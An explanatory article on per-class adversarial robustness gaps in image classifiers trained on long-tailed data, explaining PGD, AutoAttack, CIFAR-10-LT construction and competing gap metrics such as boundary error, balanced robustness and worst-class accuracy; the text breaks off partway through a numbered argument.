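# Per-class robustness gaps under long-tailed training: what they are and how they are measured

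## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and long-tailed data

An image classifier, usually a neural network, sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong class by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the network on pictures that already contain such changes. It gives only partial protection, and when some classes have thousands of training pictures and others only a hundred, the trained network usually resists attacks far better on the common classes than on the rare ones. This difference is the per-class robustness gap. Nearly everything researchers know about it comes from a few benchmark datasets of small images, from which they remove pictures to make some classes rare.

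### A small change to a picture

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that would most increase the model's error. The altered copy looked the same to the eye. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

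Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In studies of long-tailed robustness, the attacker can usually raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is written as ε = 8/255 because the software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It is an L∞ bound, which means it limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, and an attacker normally changes almost all of them. The budget is eight times the shift that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but the benchmark images are also far smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.

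Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small shifts matter using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of values. With 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each value adds only about 0.0003 on average, but the total rises by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), fooled a wide variety of models.

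### Training as a min-max problem

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the same paper reports that adding adversarial examples to the training data reduced a network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of equal size left the error above 86%, so the benefit came from the direction of the adversarial perturbations.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from:

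min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change the attacker adds, and θ is the set of network weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over the data.

The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that holds the network fixed and searches within the budget for the change that raises the loss the most. The outer step, the minimum, then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training. The two steps alternate batch after batch, so each new attack targets the current network. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory, justifies training on the worst-case pictures in this way. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and the inner search finds only an approximate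 maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked pictures fall steadily.

In practice, the average in the formula gives every training picture equal weight, whatever its class, so a class with fifty times as many pictures as another has fifty times as many terms in the sum that training reduces.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against their strongest direct attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Even on balanced data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy and left more than half of the attacked pictures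 misclassified.

### How PGD works

The usual method for the inner step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It serves both as the attack inside training and as a test afterwards. The attacker needs full access to the network's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original picture and add a random change, within the budget, to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, this shows whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
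3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then give the final picture to the classifier.

In symbols, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) ], where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture and Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the random change takes it to 123 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection brings it back to 128.

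Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 in training and 20 steps in their hardest test, with a budget of 8. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps. FGSM takes a single step of size ε, so it takes little compute but is much weaker.

### What AutoAttack adds

PGD can miss an adversarial version of an image even when one exists. Robust accuracy measured by any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a poorly suited attack makes that bound too high. PGD is prone to this error because its step size is fixed and the gradient of its usual loss can nearly vanish.

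Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack as a stricter standard test. It combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with a step of twice the budget, halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best picture found so far.
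- The same algorithm with a different loss, one that does not change when all the network's scores grow or shrink together. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per picture, and needs only the network's output scores.

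AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as robust only if all four fail. Using several attacks helps because different attacks succeed on different pictures, and a network that happens to resist one rarely resists the others. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published non-random defences, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

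### Why real data have a long tail

Most of this early work used datasets with classes of equal or nearly equal size. Real-world data is seldom so balanced, because some things are rarer than others. A skin clinic, for example, will photograph thousands of cases of eczema before it has a hundred of some rare disease. A training set is long-tailed when a few classes hold most of the examples and many classes hold few. The common classes form the head and the rare ones the tail, although studies draw the line between them in different places. The imbalance ratio (IR) is the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports an IR of 500 for the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, which has 437,513 training images of 8,142 species. The IR of the main ImageNet benchmark is 1.78.

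Imbalance harms a classifier even without an attack. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) reports results for a network trained in the ordinary way on a set of film reviews from which 90% of the negative reviews had been removed. The network misclassified 2.86% of positive reviews and 70.78% of negative ones.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that attackers can deliberately target tail classes, however rarely those classes occur in the data. A rare class with weak protection may add little to the average error rate and still be the easiest to attack.

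### How researchers make CIFAR-10-LT

To study imbalance under control, researchers take a balanced benchmark and delete training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each class, and 10,000 test images. Its long-tailed version, CIFAR-10-LT, follows a recipe that Cui and colleagues used. Number the classes from 0 to 9 and keep

nᵢ = 5,000 × μⁱ

images of class i, where μ is a constant below 1. Setting μ = IR^(−1/9) makes the sizes fall exponentially from 5,000 in class 0 to 5,000/IR in class 9. At IR 50, μ is about 0.65, so each class keeps roughly two thirds as many images as the one before. Rounding down gives these sizes:

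| Class | Training images at IR 50 | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 airplane | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 automobile | 3,237 | 1,000 |
| 2 bird | 2,096 | 1,000 |
| 3 cat | 1,357 | 1,000 |
| 4 deer | 878 | 1,000 |
| 5 dog | 568 | 1,000 |
| 6 frog | 368 | 1,000 |
| 7 horse | 238 | 1,000 |
| 8 ship | 154 | 1,000 |
| 9 truck | 100 | 1,000 |

The training set has 13,996 images, 28% of the original. The three largest classes contain 74% of them and the three smallest contain 3.5%. The truck class would have 50 images at IR 100 and 500 at IR 10.

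The usual test set is unchanged, with 1,000 images per class. Trucks count as much as airplanes in the test, although the network trained on one-fiftieth as many. Cui and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 6.61% of the unattacked test images after training on the full CIFAR-10 and 25.19% after training at IR 50.

The same procedure works for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images and 100 test images each. An IR of 10 already leaves the smallest class with only 50 training images.

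### The first study of robustness on long-tailed data

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, opened the study of adversarial robustness on such data. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, a large network called WideResNet-34-10 and a budget of 8/255. They trained the network once in the ordinary way and once adversarially, with these results:

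| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.16% | 62.33% |
| FGSM, one step | 7.01% | 33.57% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 29.30% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 28.15% |

These zeros are why per-class robustness gaps are studied in adversarially trained models. If a network gets every attacked picture wrong, its robust accuracy is zero for every class, and there is no gap to measure. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points here, but the resulting network classifies some attacked pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy can be compared across classes.

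Wu and colleagues also varied the imbalance ratio (IR). Standard adversarial training scored 25.97% under AutoAttack at IR 100 and 35.51% at IR 10. Imbalance alone may not explain the whole difference, because the IR 10 training set is also larger, with about 20,400 images compared with 12,400.

Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, named only four earlier published methods designed for adversarial training on long-tailed data. The first was RoBal, which Wu and colleagues proposed in the 2021 paper. Three of the four build on balanced softmax, a training loss that offsets the advantage of common classes by adding a term based on class size to each class score.

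## What a per-class robustness gap is

Robust accuracy over a whole test set is an average. A network can score 29% overall and still misclassify 99% of attacked truck images, so testers have to measure robust accuracy separately for each class to see how the network performs on rare ones.

### Per-class robust accuracy

Let A_c be the clean accuracy on class c and R_c the robust accuracy on the same class. If the test set holds n_c images whose true label is c, then

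R_c = (1/n_c) × Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = c ]

The sum runs over the test images of class c. Each xᵢ is an image, δᵢ is the change the attack found for it within the budget, and f gives the class the network predicts. The bracket is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong.

The measurement goes as follows:

1. Attack every test image, with the same attack and the same budget for all classes.
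2. Give the altered images to the network and record its predictions.
3. Group the images by their true label.
4. In each group, count the images the network still classifies correctly and divide by the size of the group.

Step 4 divides by the number of images in the class, including those the network misclassified before the attack. A low R_c can therefore mean that the attack works well on the class, or that the network misclassifies most of the class even without an attack.

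Balanced robustness is the equally weighted average of R_c over the classes. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) use this form in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*. Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest R_c. Many papers use robust error, 1 − R_c, which reverses the sign of a difference between two classes but keeps its size.

The images should come from the test set, because classes can rank differently by robust accuracy on training and test data. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, measured each class's robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images.

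### The robust confusion matrix

Per-class robust accuracy records how many images of a class survive an attack. A robust confusion matrix also records what the network took the others for. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, define its entry M_ij as the number of images of true class i that the network assigns to class j under attack. An invented example with three classes of 1,000 test images each:

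| True class | Predicted airplane | Predicted cat | Predicted truck | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% |
| Cat | 450 | 350 | 200 | 35% |
| Truck | 600 | 350 | 50 | 5% |

Each row adds up to the size of the class, and the diagonal holds the correct predictions. Dividing each diagonal entry by its row total gives the per-class robust accuracy:

R_c = M_cc / Σ_j M_cj

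The cells off the diagonal show where the lost images went, which for tail classes is often a head class.

Dividing by the column total instead gives the precision of the label "truck" under attack. The network labeled 350 attacked images as trucks, and 50 of them were trucks, so the precision is 14%. This figure depends on how many images of other classes the test set contains.

Not all papers lay the table out the same way. Jin and colleagues put the true class in the columns, convert counts to shares of the class and set the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class. In the example, the truck column would hold 0.60, 0.35 and 0, giving a robust error of 95%. This is the largest column sum, so it is also the worst-class robust error. A reader who mistakes this layout for Zhao and colleagues' would take the zeros on the diagonal to mean that the network has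 no robustness.

### Four quantities that papers call a gap

The word "gap" has no fixed meaning in this literature. At least four quantities go by that name or stand in for it:

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness gap | R_head − R_tail | How much more often is the network right about attacked head images than about attacked tail images? |
| Boundary error | A_c − R_c | What share of a class does the attack turn from right to wrong? |
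| Retained accuracy | R_c / A_c | Of the images the network gets right without an attack, what share does it still get right under attack? |
| Spread | for example, highest R_c − lowest R_c | How unequal are the classes, whatever their size in training? |

The first is the robustness gap proper. Papers seldom print it, because they usually give robust accuracy over all classes and over the tail, and leave out the head. On a test set with equal classes a reader can recover the missing figure. If k of the C classes form the tail,

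R_head = (C × R_all − k × R_tail) / (C − k)

Zhao and colleagues count the rarest 80% of classes as the tail. For a ResNet, a standard image network, with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, they report 26.28% robust accuracy over all ten classes and 13.19% over the eight rarest. The two most common classes must then average 78.6%, so the robustness gap is 65 points. Subtracting the tail accuracy from the overall accuracy gives only 13 points, a fifth of the true gap, because the tail makes up 80% of the classes in the overall average.

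Zhang and colleagues write the comparison in terms of loss. Their robust risk for a class, Lᵢ here, is the average over its images of the highest loss an attacker can reach. If pᵢ is the class's share of the training distribution and class 1 is the largest class, they show that

L(equal classes) − L(training distribution) = Σ (1/C − pᵢ) × (Lᵢ − L₁)

where the sum leaves out class 1. If every class had the same risk, the right-hand side would be zero and the quantity that training reduces would describe balanced performance exactly. At IR 50, trucks supply 0.7% of the training images of CIFAR-10-LT, so their weight in the sum is about 0.093. Counting errors instead of loss, a robust error 50 points higher on trucks than on airplanes would contribute 4.6 points to the difference.

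Boundary error compares a class with itself, before and after the attack. Wu and colleagues use the identity

robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error

and their main table has a column headed "Gap" that holds exactly this difference for each model, 34.18 points for standard adversarial training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, wrote the identity separately for each class, in terms of errors: robust error is the error on clean images plus the boundary error. The identity is exact if a tester counts an image as robust only when the network is right about it both before and after the attack. If the tester looks only at the attacked version, an attack can now and then push a misclassified image into its correct class, though Wu and colleagues note that this rarely happens.

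The identity holds for each class and for averages over classes, but not for worst-class figures. For standard adversarial training on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an average clean error of 15.5% and an average boundary error of 40.9%, which add up to the average robust error of 56.4%. The highest single-class values are 33.8% for clean error, 55.9% for boundary error and 82.7% for robust error. The first two add up to 89.7%, which is more than the robust error of any class, so the class with the highest clean error is not the one with the highest boundary error.

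Retained accuracy is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, whereas boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. One minus retained accuracy is the attack's success rate on images the network classified correctly without the attack. Retained accuracy is undefined for a class with zero clean accuracy and unreliable when clean accuracy is close to zero.

Spread doesn't require dividing classes into head and tail, so it also applies to balanced data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) calls it inter-class discrepancy and reports it across a wide range of datasets, network designs and training settings. Adversarial training seems to make it worse. A spread on long-tailed data therefore doesn't prove that class size caused it. Other versions compare each class with the average. Zhao and colleagues' "robust gap" is the number of points by which a class falls below the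 mean of all classes, and is zero for any class above it. Xu and colleagues allow a class's error to exceed the average by at most 5 or 7 points.

### A rare class on which the measures disagree

On balanced data, the measures usually lead to the same conclusion about which class is less robust. Xu and colleagues' network correctly classified 93% of clean automobile images and 67% of attacked ones. For cat images, the figures were 65% and 17%. The cat class has lower robust accuracy, a larger drop under attack (48 points against 26) and a lower ratio of robust to clean accuracy (26% against 72%).

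Long-tailed training can break this agreement. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50 with standard adversarial training and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. At the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, the network scored 52.71% on clean images and 29.30% under attack. On the rarest class (trucks, if the classes are in the usual order), it scored 12.7% on clean images and 1.0% under attack.

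The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the other nine classes, but it follows from the counts. The network got 5,271 of the 10,000 clean test images right. Of these, 127 were trucks, which leaves 5,144 correct out of the other 9,000, or 57.2%. Under attack it got 2,930 right, including 10 trucks, which leaves 2,920 out of 9,000, or 32.4%.

| | Trucks | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
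| Clean accuracy | 12.7% | 57.2% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | 1.0% | 32.4% |
| Boundary error | 11.7 points | 24.7 points |
| Retained accuracy | 7.9% | 56.8% |

Under attack, the network still recognised only 10 of the 127 trucks it had recognised before, so trucks have almost no protection as measured by retained accuracy. They still look like the safer class when measured by boundary error, because the attack lowers their accuracy by less than half as many points as it does for the others.

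The robustness gap between the other nine classes and trucks is 31.4 points, compared with 44.5 points without an attack. The gap under attack equals the clean gap minus the difference in boundary error, here 13.0 points. The attack narrows the gap only because the other classes have more clean accuracy to lose.

The spread is at least as large as the robustness gap, because the best class must do at least as well as the average of the nine. It is probably much larger. In a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the two most common classes averaged 78.6%, so the results behind a mean of 32.4% over nine classes vary widely.

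The gap for trucks is clearer as a ratio, because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times retained accuracy. Robust accuracy was 32 times as high on the other classes as on trucks. Clean accuracy was 4.5 times as high and retained accuracy 7.2 times as high, though the second figure is rough because only ten trucks were still classified correctly under attack. Raising only the trucks' retained accuracy to the other classes' level would bring their robust accuracy to 7.2%, and raising only their clean accuracy would bring it to 4.5%, so neither change alone would close the gap.

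The split can be quite different. Cho and colleagues ran the same kind of training on CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10 and counted the ten rarest classes as the tail. Accuracy on those classes was 20.4% on clean images and 7.7% under attack. The overall figures, 42.73% and 17.31%, imply 45.2% and 18.4% for the other ninety classes. Under attack, the model kept nearly the same share of its clean accuracy on both groups, 38% on the tail and 41% on the rest. Matching the other classes' retained share would add only about 0.6 points to the tail's robust accuracy, while matching their clean accuracy would add about 9. On that dataset, the robustness gap therefore comes mostly from the model's lower clean accuracy on rare classes.

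Ratios have their own weakness because they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The predictions that give the 32-fold difference in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT give only about a 1.5-fold difference in robust error (99.0% against 67.6%).

### Why a rarely recognised class can show a small boundary error

Boundary error counts only examples that the network classifies correctly before the attack, so a class's boundary error cannot exceed its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy on trucks was 12.7%, and the attack reduced it by 11.7 points. A network that never predicted "truck" would have a boundary error of zero on trucks.

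Low clean accuracy in rare classes is common in these experiments. Wu and colleagues observed that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more in rare classes than in common ones. Because a class's boundary error can't exceed its clean accuracy, this also lowers the maximum possible boundary error in the classes where the network is weakest.

Ranking training methods by boundary error can therefore place a much worse method first. In the same comparison by Cho and colleagues, a variant of adversarial training called MART scored 5.0% on clean trucks and 0.5% on attacked ones, a boundary error of 4.5 points. Their own method scored 73.8% and 36.9%, a boundary error of 36.9 points. MART's boundary error was about one eighth as large, but the network trained with their method classified attacked trucks correctly more than seventy times as often.

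Whether the head or the tail has the larger boundary error can depend on which classes count as the tail. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy was 56.33% over all classes and 46.27% over the rarest eight, which implies 96.6% for the two most common. On these figures, the attack lowers accuracy by 17.9 points on the two most common classes and by 33.1 points on the other eight, so a tail made up of those eight has the larger boundary error. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, where trucks are the only tail class, the tail has the smaller boundary error. The two results are consistent if the most common classes lose little accuracy because they withstand the attack, the middle classes lose a lot, and the rarest lose little because the network seldom recognised them even without an attack.

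### Equal gaps in unequal networks

A robustness gap is the difference in robust accuracy between two groups of classes, so it doesn't measure how accurate the network is on either group. Suppose one network has a robust accuracy of 60% on every head class and 30% on every tail class, and another has 40% and 10%. Both have a gap of 30 points, but the second is 20 points worse on every class. The range and standard deviation across classes are also the same for both networks, because subtracting the same amount from every class's accuracy doesn't change them.

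Cho and colleagues' results come close to this case. RoBal, the method from Wu and colleagues' 2021 paper, scored 33.1% on attacked truck images and, derived as before, 35.6% on the other nine classes. Cho and colleagues' own method scored 36.9% and 39.1%. The gaps are nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.2 points, but RoBal scored 3.8 points lower on trucks and 3.5 points lower on the other classes.

A network can have no gap because it has no robustness, like Wu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network. Boundary error and retained accuracy can mislead in a similar way. A classifier that labels every image "airplane" gives the same output under any attack, so its boundary error is zero in all ten classes and its retained accuracy on airplanes is 100%, even though it misclassifies every image of the other nine classes.

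Real methods show a milder form of the same problem. Three rows from Wu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, tested with AutoAttack, give results for all classes combined. The first row uses a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the direction of the network's internal features and ignores their magnitude.

| Adversarial training with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Retained accuracy |
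|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | 56.59% | 27.23% | 29.36 points | 48.1% |
| Ordinary linear classifier | 62.33% | 28.15% | 34.18 points | 45.2% |
| Linear classifier and balanced softmax | 74.46% | 30.55% | 43.91 points | 41.0% |

Robust accuracy rises from top to bottom, while boundary error and retained accuracy both get worse. The last network recognises many more images, but keeps only some of the additional ones under attack and loses most of them. A designer who chose by boundary error or retained accuracy would pick the cosine classifier, which gets the fewest attacked images right. These two measures help explain robust accuracy but cannot replace it. Readers can calculate all four measures from the clean and robust accuracy of every class, but they cannot recover those accuracies from a gap alone.

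## What an average hides: test sets, tail groups and the worst class

Overall robust accuracy is a weighted mean of the per-class values. If a test set holds N images and n_c of them belong to class c, then

R_all = Σ (n_c / N) × R_c

Each class's weight in the overall figure is its share of the test images, so the same network can score very differently under the same attack on two test sets. If there are C classes with the same number of test images each, every weight is 1/C and the overall figure equals balanced robustness. If the test set has the same long-tailed mix as the training set, a few head classes have most of the weight.

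### The same network on two test sets

Average accuracy under attack depends heavily on the mix of classes in the test set. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet at IR 50 with standard adversarial training, and it averaged 78.6% under attack on airplanes and automobiles. These two classes make up a fifth of the balanced test set but 8,237 of the 13,996 training images.

| | Robust accuracy | Weight, equal classes | Weight, training mix |
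|---|---|---|---|
| Two most common classes | 78.6% | 20% | 58.9% |
| Eight rarest classes | 13.2% | 80% | 41.1% |
| Overall robust accuracy | | 26.3% | 51.7% |

A tester who drew images in the training mix would report about 52% for this network, twice the published figure.

This estimate assumes that the classes within each group are equally robust. The two group averages don't determine the individual class values, but they do restrict the result to between 44% and 65%. If the more common classes in each group are also the more robust ones, the result is above 52%.

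The earlier formula for recovering the head's accuracy assumed a balanced test set. In general, if w is the tail's share of the test images,

R_head = (R_all − w × R_tail) / (1 − w)

On a balanced test set, w is the tail's share of the classes, here 0.8. Using 0.8 with the 51.7% from a long-tailed test set would give a head accuracy of 206%, which is impossible, so the mistake is easy to notice. With a smaller tail, the same mistake can produce a believable number.

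### Balanced robustness

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, argued that studies of long-tailed robustness had relied on ordinary accuracy, in which large classes can outweigh small ones. Research on long-tailed data without attacks often uses balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the per-class accuracies. *TAET* applied the same mean to attacked images, named the result balanced robustness and proposed it as a standard measure.

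The TAET paper's own results are good evidence for it. The table compares AT-BSL, which is adversarial training with balanced softmax, with TAET, the paper's two-stage training method. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10-LT under PGD.

| IR | AT-BSL, overall | AT-BSL, balanced | TAET, overall | TAET, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.53% | 26.86% | 38.17% | 35.15% |
| 20 | 37.96% | 22.56% | 41.69% | 33.98% |
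| 50 | 46.05% | 20.87% | 46.98% | 29.35% |
| 100 | 49.03% | 19.17% | 49.95% | 26.53% |

AT-BSL's overall robustness rises as the rare classes get rarer, but its balanced robustness, which counts each class equally, falls by almost 8 points over the same range. At IR 50 and IR 100, AT-BSL and TAET are within a point of each other overall, while TAET leads by 8.5 and 7.4 points on the balanced measure. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. At IR 10, standard adversarial training beats AT-BSL by 37.70% to 36.53% overall but loses by 25.69% to 26.86% on the balanced measure.

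On a balanced test set, the overall and balanced columns would be identical, so Wang and colleagues must have used an unbalanced one. At IR 10, AT-BSL's clean accuracy was 78.29% on ships, 70.48% on horses and 66% on trucks, which matches 101 correct out of 129 images, 117 out of 166 and 66 out of 100. Reducing a test set of 1,000 images per class by the same recipe as the training set gives those class sizes. Airplanes would then make up 24% of the test images at IR 10 and 40% at IR 100, which helps explain why the overall score rises.

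Wang and colleagues present balanced robustness as a new metric for long-tailed learning, but it adds information to overall robust accuracy only when the test classes differ in size. The usual CIFAR-10 test set is balanced, so the two measures are equal there, and Wu and colleagues had already reported overall robust accuracy on it in 2021. Per-class results were not new either. *Revisiting Adversarial Training* (Yue, 2024) had plotted the robustness of several methods class by class.

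That is common outside the standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also used DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, with an imbalance ratio of 58.66. A network that gave every image the same diagnosis would have a balanced robustness of 14.3% under any attack, whichever diagnosis it gave, but its overall robust accuracy would depend on how common that diagnosis was. In their tests under 20-step PGD, TAET reached a balanced robustness of 29.26%, AT-BSL 27.85% and MART 16.59%, which is only about 2.3 percentage points above what a constant diagnosis would get.

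### What equal weights still conceal

Weighting the classes equally stops the head classes from dominating, but the result is still an average. Cho and colleagues trained the following methods at IR 50 and tested them on the balanced CIFAR-10 test set. The figures are for 20-step PGD at each method's most robust checkpoint. Subtracting the truck class from the total gives the column for the other nine classes.

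| Method | All ten classes | Trucks | Other nine classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 35.33% | 33.1% | 35.6% | 2.5 points |
| AT-BSL | 35.87% | 22.0% | 37.4% | 15.4 points |
| AWP | 32.42% | 0.2% | 36.0% | 35.8 points |

RoBal and AT-BSL correct for class size during training, but AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its training images, does not.

AT-BSL has a slightly higher average than RoBal but is 11 points worse on trucks. The AWP network correctly classified only 2 of 1,000 attacked trucks, yet its average is less than 3 points below RoBal's. With ten classes, each contributes a tenth of the average, so if RoBal's accuracy on trucks fell from 33.1% to zero, its average would fall by only 3.3 points. If one class fell from 30% to zero, the average would fall by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.15 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

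Under AutoAttack, AWP overtakes RoBal, with 30.35% accuracy over all classes against 28.83%. Cho and colleagues report accuracy on trucks only under PGD, where AWP had almost no robustness on that class. Readers who prefer AutoAttack, the stricter attack, therefore have only the average, which favours AWP.

An average can also barely change while head and tail accuracy move in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues removed one component of their own training method, a term that pushes rare classes away from the classes the network confuses them with. Overall robust accuracy rose from 34.92% to 35.41%, but accuracy on the eight rarest classes fell from 27.06% to 24.61%. These figures imply that average accuracy on the other two classes, airplanes and automobiles, rose about 12 points, from 66.4% to 78.6%. Judged by overall robust accuracy alone, the component would seem slightly harmful,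 even though it helped the eight rarest classes on average.

### Where the tail begins

Reporting a separate figure for the tail partly avoids this problem, but researchers define the tail very differently. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying each definition to CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50.

| Study | Tail on CIFAR-10-LT | Share of training images | Largest tail class |
|---|---|---|---|
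| Cho and colleagues | the rarest class | 0.7% | 100 images |
| Wang and colleagues | the five rarest classes | 10.2% | 568 images |
| Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | the eight rarest classes | 41.1% | 2,096 images |

On larger datasets, Cho and colleagues define the tail as the ten rarest of 100 classes on CIFAR-100 and the 20 rarest of 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues always use the rarest 80% of classes, because long-tailed distributions typically follow the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the classes hold four fifths of the data. The benchmarks are less skewed than that, since the most common fifth of the classes holds 59% of the training images on CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50 and 41% on CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10. On CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, the 80% tail includes birds, which have 21 times as many training images as trucks.

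Because these definitions differ so much, similar networks can get very different tail scores. For standard adversarial training at IR 50, under the same attack, Cho and colleagues report a tail accuracy of 1.0% and Zhao and colleagues report 13.19%. Overall accuracy cannot explain the gap, because Cho and colleagues' network has the higher overall score (29.30% against 26.28%). Its final checkpoint scores 26.98% overall, close to Zhao and colleagues' network, but still only 2.2% on the tail. The two results are compatible, because if trucks scored about 2% in Zhao and colleagues' network too, the other seven tail classes would average about 15%.

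The same effect can appear within one network. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, at an imbalance ratio of 10, scored 10% on attacked images of trucks, an average of 15.7% on the five rarest classes and 25.7% on all ten. A broader tail includes classes with more training images, which moves the tail score towards the overall average.

How the tail is defined may also change which method looks best. On the eight-class tail, Zhao and colleagues found that AWP scored higher than standard adversarial training, 17.77% against 13.19%. On trucks alone, Cho and colleagues found that it scored lower, 0.2% against 1.0%, and was the lowest of the eight methods they compared. The two studies used different networks, so the definition may not be the only reason for the difference. But AWP could well help moderately rare classes while doing nothing for the rarest one.

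Results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues built their Tiny-ImageNet-LT from the first 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, while Zhao and colleagues used all 200. Both applied standard adversarial training to a WideResNet, a wider version of the ResNet design, and both took the rarest 80% of classes as the tail. The tail scored 14.04% in the 20-class version and 8.43% in the 200-class version. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time with 20 classes and 0.5% with 200.

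A tail chosen by training size also leaves out common classes that are hard to defend, so a tester has to check every class to find the weakest. Wang and colleagues found that AT-BSL did poorly on cats (class 3) as well as on the rarest classes, although cats are the fourth most common class. Within the tail, robustness doesn't always follow size. In their adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack was 19.3% for horses and 14.7% for dogs, although dogs had more training examples.

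### The argument for the worst class

An average over test images uses the test set's weights, and balanced robustness uses equal ones. Another possibility is to let the attacker choose the weights. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, developed this idea for balanced data. They proposed training a network to solve

min_θ max_c L_c(θ)

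where L_c is the robust risk of class c, its average loss under the worst attack. The formula keeps the usual search for the worst change to each picture and adds a search for the worst class. As an argument for measuring worst-class robust accuracy, the reasoning needs four steps:

1. The attacker can choose which class to attack as well as how to alter the picture.
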